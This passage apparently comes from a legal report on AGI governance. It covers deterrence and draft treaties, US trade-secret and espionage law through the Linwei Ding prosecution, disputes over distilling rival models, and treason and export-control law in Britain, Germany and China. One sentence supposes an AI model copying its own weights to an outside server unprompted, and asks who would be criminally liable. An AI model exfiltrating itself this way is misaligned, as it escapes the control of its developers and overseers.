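Nobody knows whether governments would follow the MAIM strategy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless at about 70%. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a strategy can probably fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed. Delaney also observes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while a missile strike on a rival's civilian data centres would be far outside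 current practice.

### Limits that states could accept

Under the Nicaragua judgment, the straightforward way to make AGI illegal for states is to get them to agree not to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and would help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop countries that had not joined. Those countries would also lose access to AI chips.

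A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed out could lawfully continue its project. The members could refuse to sell that country chips, since states are generally free to choose what they export unless a trade agreement limits them, but the treaty could not give them a right to bomb it.

The UN Security Council can declare an AGI project a threat to international peace, impose sanctions on any country and authorise force. In 2004 it ordered every state to prevent private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it could issue a similar order about AGI. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any of these measures. The Council could therefore in principle stop an AGI project in a smaller country with no ally among those five, but not one in California or Beijing that the US or Chinese government wanted to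 protect.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

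A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court required a clear intention to be bound, which is hard to find in one minister's summary of a private conversation. Even if the promise about military decisions is binding, it covers only how the two countries use AI in war and doesn't stop either from building AGI.

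## When does taking AI technology become a crime?

Taking AI technology from an American company is a federal crime if the technology is a trade secret and the thief intends to profit from it or help a foreign government. Copying a frontier model's secret weights without permission would almost certainly qualify. Training a rival model on answers that a company sells to the public probably isn't theft, although lying to get them may be fraud.

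### Two crimes and a lawsuit

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. One of them, Section 1832 of Title 18, covers theft for commercial gain. A prosecutor must prove that the accused knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission, meant to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

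The secret must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce. In 2012 an appeals court freed Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied the source code of Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system, because the bank used the system only internally and never meant to sell it. Congress widened the wording that year. A lab building AGI might keep its best model to itself and sell only what the model designs, and Section 1832 would probably protect that model now.

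Section 1831 covers economic espionage. Prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which means an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Under the Second Circuit appeals court's 2024 ruling in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng*, the benefit can be strategic or reputational rather than economic, and the government need not have asked for the secret. Prosecutors don't have to show harm to the owner, and the section has no commerce requirement.

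U.S. Code's *Sec. 1831* (2021) sets a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for an individual. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the stolen trade secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater, including the research costs it avoided. A state-owned company that stole a model it would have spent $1 billion to develop could face a fine of $3 billion.

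Attempts and conspiracies are crimes under both sections. An engineer who sells a drive to an undercover FBI agent could therefore be guilty of attempted economic espionage, even though a treason charge would probably fail.

Section 1837 extends the Act to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if somebody commits an act in furtherance of the offence inside the United States. That act can be fairly minor. Engineers at Motorola's office in Malaysia left for Hytera, a Chinese rival, and took thousands of confidential documents. In 2024 an appeals court held that American law reached Hytera's foreign sales because the company had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows. The Act might likewise apply to a foreign lab that stole weights from a data centre in Ireland and then advertised the model to Americans, but it would not apply on that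 basis to a foreign army that used the weights only for itself.

That ruling came in a civil case under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court. A judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, the judge can have the stolen material seized before the defendant knows about the lawsuit, which would be useful against someone who could copy the weights elsewhere within minutes.

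### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The main test of how the Economic Espionage Act applies to AI is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, its systems built on graphics chips bought from other companies, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the categories includes a model's weights or training instructions.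 Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, and The Wire China reported that they alleged 105 separate trade secrets.

Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had also founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. One of its documents referred to Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States so that Ding would appear to be at work. Ding resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January.

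Google had guards, access logs, two-factor authentication and software that monitored data transfers, and it restricted the most sensitive files to employees who needed them. Ding still got documents past these defences for almost a year. This did not defeat the case against him, because the law only requires an owner to take reasonable measures to protect a secret.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

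Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Ding argued before trial that espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument but warned that prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025)).

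At trial, prosecutors relied on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

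On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, mostly because the evidence about the Chinese government dated from after the uploads. The charges concerned uploads that ended in spring 2023, but that evidence came from September to December of that year. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets themselves.

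Ding downloaded the files again in December 2023, when the evidence of his intent was stronger. But Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing in June that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial with "a few sentences", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

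The theft convictions stood. Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit Zhisuan and himself (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026)), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, or $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

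Both sides are appealing. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial.

The government has meanwhile punished Ding's company, Zhisuan, without a jury. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned it, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law covers significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten US security or the US economy, whether or not a foreign government benefits. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), although the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing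 to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### How hard is it to prove a link to a foreign state?

Prosecutors can still prove economic espionage without a spy after Chhabria's ruling. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, hid 40 files about turbine seals inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed it home. He was building two companies in China at the time and seeking money from local governments there. The companies were also preparing agreements with state universities and a state-owned research institute. The Second Circuit upheld Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Unlike Ding, Zheng was dealing with state bodies at the time of the thefts.

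Prosecutors have had less success in the Northern District of California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In 2024 a judge there acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group accused of buying DuPont's secret process for making white pigment. The department had pursued Pangang for more than a decade and ended the case a week into the trial without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). But Walter Liew, the Californian engineer who supplied the process to Pangang, had already received a 15-year sentence. Convicting the person who sells a secret seems to be easier than convicting the foreign company that buys it.

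### Would the Act protect weights and training methods?

A lab's weights would make a stronger trade secret case than Ding's documents. Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets, but weights that a lab has never released are plainly secret and valuable. Two labs also cannot independently arrive at the same billions of numbers, so a rival found with a lab's weights on its server could hardly claim to have developed them itself.

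Training methods are harder to protect. A researcher who moves to another lab takes a lot of knowledge along without copying a file, and much of it may be ordinary professional skill or already in published papers. The second lab may also have discovered the same method independently, which is lawful. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of acquiring xAI's secrets by hiring its engineers, because the complaint described what departing employees had done but not enough about what OpenAI itself had done. The judge allowed xAI to try again.

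The espionage ruling in Ding's case would not help an engineer who hands a drive containing model weights directly to a foreign official. Delivering a trade secret is a separate act under section 1831, and here the recipient would be the foreign government. The ruling would matter more if an engineer stole the weights to start a company and only later thought of selling them to a state. Prosecutors would then do better to base the espionage charge on the sale and charge the original theft under section 1832.

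If a model copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to, nobody would be guilty of stealing them, because both crimes require a person who acts knowingly. But someone who found the copy, knew where it came from and kept it to sell could be guilty of receiving a stolen secret, if a court accepted that a model can steal.

### Is distillation theft?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is harder to call theft. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling somebody else's.

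In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In material published with a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The White House has also accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale" and promised to share intelligence with American labs, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot by name.

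Even if all of this is true, it is unclear whether anybody stole a trade secret. A single answer from a public model is not secret, because the developer gives it to a customer who is normally free to show it to anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their rights in a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works.

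The labs' best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a dispute between companies that provided life insurance quotes. Anybody could get a quote free from Compulife's website, but a hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes might amount to stealing the database behind them, even if each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had stolen the database.

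Sixteen million exchanges with Claude look similar to Compulife's quotes, but the quotes were pieces of its database, and a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. The distilling lab ends up with different weights that produce somewhat similar answers. A court might still decide that the lab had acquired a secret if it had used deceptive prompts to extract something the developer deliberately hides, such as the full reasoning behind an answer. The developer would have a stronger claim in that case than over ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

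A criminal case would be harder than a civil one. Prosecutors would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the answers contained a trade secret and that the accused had the knowledge the crime requires, while judges still disagreed about the law. For economic espionage, they would also have to prove that the accused intended to benefit the Chinese state, which would be harder because DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies.

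### Terms of use and computer fraud

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A customer who does so anyway has broken a contract, which is not theft, but the developer can close the account or sue.

It usually isn't computer fraud either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account does not commit computer fraud by using Claude's answers for a forbidden purpose.

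A customer that keeps using an AI model after the developer has shut it out may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself to violate the Act, but that a company had violated it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its connections. A Chinese lab that returned under false names after Anthropic had expelled it would be in much the same position.

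Prosecutors might do best to charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. Prosecutors would have to prove that the lab told lies that mattered to the seller, but not that anything was a trade secret. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the fraudster need not intend to cause the victim a financial loss, so the lab could not defend itself by showing that it had paid full price for its false accounts. It could still argue that access to a model is not "property".

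No American prosecutor appears to have charged anyone for distilling a model. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would have the government identify foreign companies that extract the key technical features of closed American models, and would let it impose sanctions on them. The bill does not seem to have become law. The 2022 law used against Zhisuan might already allow such sanctions, if the State Department were willing to call distillation a theft of trade secrets. Sanctions would be easier to impose than a prison sentence, since the people responsible are mostly in China.

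### When the Espionage Act would apply

The Espionage Act of 1917, under which prosecutors charged the Rosenbergs, protects the country's defence secrets, not a company's commercial ones. Section 793 of Title 18 makes it a crime to wrongly obtain or pass on "information relating to the national defense", punishable by up to ten years in prison. Section 794 covers giving such information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help the foreign country. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death in some cases, including those involving nuclear weapons or war plans.

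If the Pentagon trained a model on classified data, the model's weights would almost certainly be national defence information. The weights of a commercial model that a lab had adapted for a classified military network probably would be too. The harder case is a general-purpose model that a private lab trained with its own money.

Neither section requires the information to be classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to include "related activities of national preparedness". A model that can break into military networks would seem to fit that reading. A prosecutor could add that officials already call frontier AI essential to national security and that Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for that reason.

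The defence would rely on *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had sent Germany detailed reports about the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues and conversations with people in the business. An appeals court reversed his espionage conviction because the information was available to anyone willing to look for it, and the armed services had not tried to keep it secret. Later judges have told juries to ask whether the government held the information closely. A private lab holds its model weights closely, but the government may not have a copy.

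This seems to be the better reading of the later cases, though those courts were dealing with leaks of the government's own information and had no reason to consider a private secret of military importance. The government could strengthen its position well before any theft by buying the model for defence work and requiring the lab to guard it.

Prosecutors can also avoid the argument by charging a trade-secret crime, even when the technology is military. An engineer, Chenguang Gong, took more than 3,600 files from a private company in the Los Angeles area. Some of the files described technology developed for the US government to detect nuclear missile launches. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

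### Why the builder is safe

Trade-secret law protects the secret's owner, and in an AGI project the owner is normally the builder. A lab that develops AGI from its own research steals nothing, even if the result is dangerous and another lab reached it first.

These laws can stop a project only if the builder stole technology. Suppose a rival used stolen training methods to build its own AGI. The owner could ask a judge to forbid the rival from using them, which might shut the project down. But the order would protect the owner's lead, not the public, and the owner could end the case by selling the rival a licence. When Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, accused Uber of using its stolen secrets, the two settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million, and Uber's programme continued.

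The same laws can make it harder for outsiders to learn what a lab is building. An engineer who published a secret AGI design as a warning might not be guilty under section 1832, which requires intent to benefit somebody economically, but the lab could still sue. Congress gave whistleblowers immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore safely tell the FBI that the lab's executives planned a coup, but might have no violation to report if all they knew was that the lab was about to build something more powerful than the government.

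## How would British, European and Chinese law answer?

Building AGI is not in itself a crime under British, German or Chinese law either. Prosecutors in all three countries would have to show that the builder meant to displace the government, but they could often act earlier than American prosecutors. In China, they would not have to prove any plan to use force. China has also proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its most powerful models. Neither Britain nor the EU requires such licences.

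### Plotting against the state

The American definition of treason comes from England's Treason Act 1351, which is still in force. The English Act also covers planning the king's death, and judges later stretched that clause to include plots to depose him. The drafters of the US Constitution left the clause out.

Prosecutors could apply the *Treason Felony Act 1848* to an AGI plot more easily. Under section 3, a person can be imprisoned for life for intending to depose the monarch and expressing that intention in print, in writing or by an outward act. The section applies to "any person whatsoever", so, unlike the American law on seditious conspiracy, it could cover a founder who plotted alone.

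Planning to leave the king on the throne would not give the founder a defence to treason. In *Rex v Charles Gavan Duffy* (1848), the trial of an Irish newspaper editor, the judge said it was enough to intend to set up a body that would exercise the functions of government and "virtually to supersede the Queen's authority". Taken literally, this might cover a company that planned, even without violence, to become the real government by making ministers depend on it.

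A modern court would probably not go that far. In *Regina v Her Majesty’s Attorney General ex parte Rusbridger and Another* (2003), the editor of *The Guardian* asked the courts to declare that the newspaper could lawfully campaign for a republic. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case unnecessary. Judges would now have to interpret section 3 in line with human rights law, so peaceful republicans commit no crime. A prosecutor who charged one would become "a laughing stock". The section remains in force against violent plots. There is still a little doubt about a peaceful takeover, because *Rusbridger* concerned people who argue for a new form of government, not a company that quietly tries to become the government.

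British prosecutors who discovered an AI coup would probably prefer the Terrorism Act 2000 to the 1848 Act, because they have hardly used the 1848 Act since the nineteenth century. The 2000 Act's definition of terrorism includes seriously disrupting an electronic system to influence the government for a political cause. A 2006 Act makes it a crime to prepare such an attack, even for one person acting alone. Prosecutors could therefore charge someone who planned to lock officials out of their computers without having to argue, as American prosecutors would, that this was "force".

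In Germany the equivalent crime is high treason. Section 81 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who tries, by force or the threat of force, to end the Federal Republic's existence or change its constitutional order. The normal penalty is between ten years and life in prison. Section 82 protects the German states in a similar way. Under section 83, preparing a specific act of high treason against the federal government normally carries one to ten years in prison, even if the person goes no further.

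Section 83 covers preparation, which American treason law leaves out. If a founder in Munich trained a model in order to seize the army's drones, the training could be criminal preparation, even if the founder had no accomplices. The founder wouldn't have to intend to fire the drones, because a threat of force is enough. But the plan must be specific, so building a very powerful model in the vague hope of ruling Germany one day would probably not qualify.

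German prosecutors use these sections. In March 2025 a court in Koblenz convicted members of a group that had planned to cause a nationwide blackout, kidnap the health minister and install a new government. The kidnapping would have involved violence, so the case doesn't settle whether switching off the power alone counts as force.

China's law is the broadest. Article 105 of the Criminal Law punishes people who organise, plot or carry out a scheme to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and it does not mention force. Ringleaders face ten years to life in prison. Inciting subversion is a separate crime under the same article. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for incitement over several essays and a manifesto calling for constitutional democracy.

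Article 105 would therefore apply to an AGI project more easily than the British or German laws would. A Chinese founder who planned to make the ministries dependent on the company's AI and then dictate policy to them could be guilty without planning an attack. Since 2018, the constitution has described Communist Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a court could treat a plan to sideline the Party as a plan to overthrow the system.

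The article is also the least predictable, because Chinese courts answer to the Party. A lab that builds AGI with the leadership's support would not be prosecuted under it, while a founder who falls out with the leadership could face charges on weak evidence. Germany's law is narrower, but it makes much clearer what a lab must not do.

### Exporting a model from Europe

The EU's dual-use regulation, number 2021/821, resembles the American EAR. Companies need a licence from a national authority to export items on a common list from the EU. The list has no entry for the weights of a general-purpose AI model. An update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced chips, but not AI models.

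Suppose the French developer Mistral trains a frontier model in Paris. Copying the weights to a data centre in Virginia is an export, since the regulation covers electronic transfers, but it normally needs no licence. Copying them to Berlin is not an export. Giving them to a Chinese engineer who lives in Paris and works for Mistral is not an export either, because the EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule.

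The French government could still require a licence in particular cases, where an unlisted item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The American government does much the same with an is-informed letter. An EU member state can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security, so France could put frontier weights on its own national list. But Mistral could then send the weights to another EU country and export them from there, unless that country chose to enforce the French control.

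Britain has kept an export control system similar to the EU's since leaving. Its strategic export control lists cover military and dual-use items and have no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. Britain can add one without waiting for other countries. In April 2024 it introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some chip technology.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives British ministers a more flexible power, which lets them block the purchase of a company, or of an asset such as intellectual property, on national security grounds. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could presumably also stop a London lab from licensing its model weights to a foreign buyer, but they could not use the Act to stop the lab from training a model for itself.

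### The models China wants to control

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. The catalogue has affected AI companies before. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

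On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), exports of six of the AI technologies would be prohibited, and companies could export the other 17 only with a licence.

The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code and rewrites it to escape detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes high-performance AI agents used in such systems, and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The group also covers certain tools for checking whether media are authentic.

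For AGI, the most important entry in the restricted group covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under it if its training used at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export. Other entries cover AI chip design, software that finds security flaws, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

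The first threshold, 10^26 operations, is the same as in 4E091, the repealed American control. On its own, it would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the closest had used about a fifth of that number. But four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one task, and counting operations understates the capability of such models.

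The top-ten test would almost certainly cover a Chinese AGI, even if its developer used too little computing power to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. But the test makes it hard to predict which models would need a licence. The draft does not name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk notes that a ranking could measure safety, training efficiency or popularity, as well as general ability. A lab might need a licence for a mediocre model that happened to be popular, then stop needing one a few months later, once ten better models had come out.

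A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", which is less sensitive than core data but could still endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. A lab might need a licence to export such a model even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft makes exceptions, such as for a model whose training data was no more than 0.1% important data, provided the lab took certain precautions.

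### When does a Chinese model leave China?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic left open whether a company exports a model when a foreigner sends it a prompt. Under China's rules, the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to a commerce ministry statement reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has a model on the restricted list. If a programmer in Toronto uses it through an app, a website or a programming interface, the lab needs no export licence, because the programmer receives answers, not the model. If the lab sends the weights to a Canadian company to run on that company's computers, the lab needs a licence, even if it keeps the intellectual property. Copying the weights to the lab's own cloud servers in Singapore is also an export, but the lab could get an automatic licence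 because it would still control the model.

The ministry also left out "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's phone or computer. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that it has not defined the term precisely. A lab could be tempted to call a fairly capable model lightweight and hand it over without a licence.

These rules are clearer than Commerce's order and would disrupt business much less. They also leave foreign labs a large opening to distil restricted models. The Chinese government seems willing to accept this for now, perhaps because Chinese labs have so far been accused of distilling American models more often than American labs have been accused of distilling Chinese ones.

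The draft treats open-source technology generously. Weights that are already public fall outside the controls. A lab that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would give it permission almost as soon as it applied. Unlike under the American exemption for published weights, officials would at least learn of the release in advance and could object if the model looked like AGI. Automatic licences would cover only restricted technologies, so a lab apparently could not use one to publish a prohibited malware-writing system.

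ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. That would work against the measure's aim of keeping powerful AI under control.

One part of the announcement has been binding since 16 October. Anyone exporting a technology in the draft must first register with the commerce ministry. This applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users or letting a foreign entity take control of it, including deals already under way. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement.

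Registration has not stopped companies from exporting so far. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published two days later in the state-run Global Times, still described the additions as proposals. So did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December. No final list appears to have come out by then.

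Even the final version would probably not restrict training. A Chinese lab could build AGI in China, keep the weights there and sell the system's answers worldwide without an export licence.

### How China took Manus back from Meta

Chinese officials undid Meta's purchase of Manus without needing the new catalogue. Manus makes AI agents that can carry out long tasks such as market research and programming. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion, and said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its Chinese operations.

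On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, banned Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one line long and gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had fully complied with the law.

The commission acted through the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Under 2021 rules, that office can review a foreign purchase of a Chinese business in an important sector and reverse it. Officials had also considered export controls. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that they didn't rely on these because export controls can stop a company from transferring technology but can't cancel a change of ownership. According to the firm, this was the first completed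 deal that China had ordered companies to unwind under the 2021 rules.

The hard legal question is why an American company's purchase of a Singapore company counted as foreign investment in China. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that officials looked at where the technology, staff and data had come from, and treated the move to Singapore as a change of form. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The theory Zhou describes could cover almost any AI company with Chinese founders and research done in China, and officials didn't have to defend it in public because they gave no reasons.

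Meta nevertheless complied. In June it cut off Manus staff from its internal data, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). By August the Chinese internet company Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, which may have made it reluctant to defy the order. In October Manus raised more than $500 million.

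In ChinaTalk's view, the new registration rules turn the Manus decision into a general policy, because they apply when a foreign entity takes control of Chinese technology. Once the catalogue is final, such a deal could need an export licence as well as a security review. Moving listed technology to Singapore would itself be an export, so a company would need permission for the move, even if it might argue afterwards that its technology was no longer "in China".

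The order did not limit what Manus could build. The company kept developing agents under its old shareholders, and in September it released a new app for creating them. China used its law to decide who would own the technology, much as the United States does when it blocks a Chinese purchase of an American lab.

### Stealing AI for a foreign state

Britain's National Security Act 2023 contains two offences that could apply to an engineer who copies a London lab's weights for a foreign government. Section 2 covers obtaining, copying, keeping or disclosing a trade secret without authority, and carries up to 14 years in prison. Section 1 covers "protected information" and carries up to life in prison, but prosecutors must also show that the engineer acted for a purpose they knew, or should have known, would harm the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.

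Both offences require a link to a foreign power. Prosecutors can prove the link by showing either that the engineer acted on a foreign power's behalf and knew or should have known this, or that the engineer intended to benefit a foreign power. They don't have to identify which power the engineer meant to help.

Section 1 could protect a private lab's weights more reliably than the US Espionage Act. Information is protected if someone restricts access to it to protect the country's safety or interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect them to. A British court could therefore ask whether it is reasonable to expect access to a dangerous model to be restricted, without having to decide whether the government had kept it secret.

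An engineer who did in London what Linwei Ding did at Google might also be easier to convict of espionage, even if the evidence about a foreign government dated from after the copying. Section 2 covers keeping a trade secret, so a British prosecutor could bring charges over the months when the engineer still had the files and was seeking state customers. The prosecutor would still need to prove that the engineer intended to benefit the Chinese state and not merely a start-up in Shanghai.

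English law is much weaker if the thief has no foreign state in mind. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who took an exam paper to read the questions had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property under the Theft Act. An engineer who copies weights for a rival British lab may be guilty of fraud or computer misuse, and the owner can sue, but the copying itself isn't theft. Germany's trade secrets law makes such copying a crime, with a higher maximum sentence if the engineer knows that someone will use the secret abroad.

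China added a crime of commercial espionage to its Criminal Law in 2021. It covers stealing or buying trade secrets for any foreign institution, organisation or individual, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the recipient has links to a government. An engineer who passed DeepSeek's unpublished training methods to an American company could be guilty even if the US government knew nothing about it.

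Taiwan's National Security Act, amended in 2022, protects secrets about "national core key technologies", which are those the government considers essential. Stealing such a secret for a foreign state or an organisation it controls carries five to 12 years in prison. Taking one with the intention of using it abroad is a separate offence that carries three to ten years, even if the person had no plan to help a government.

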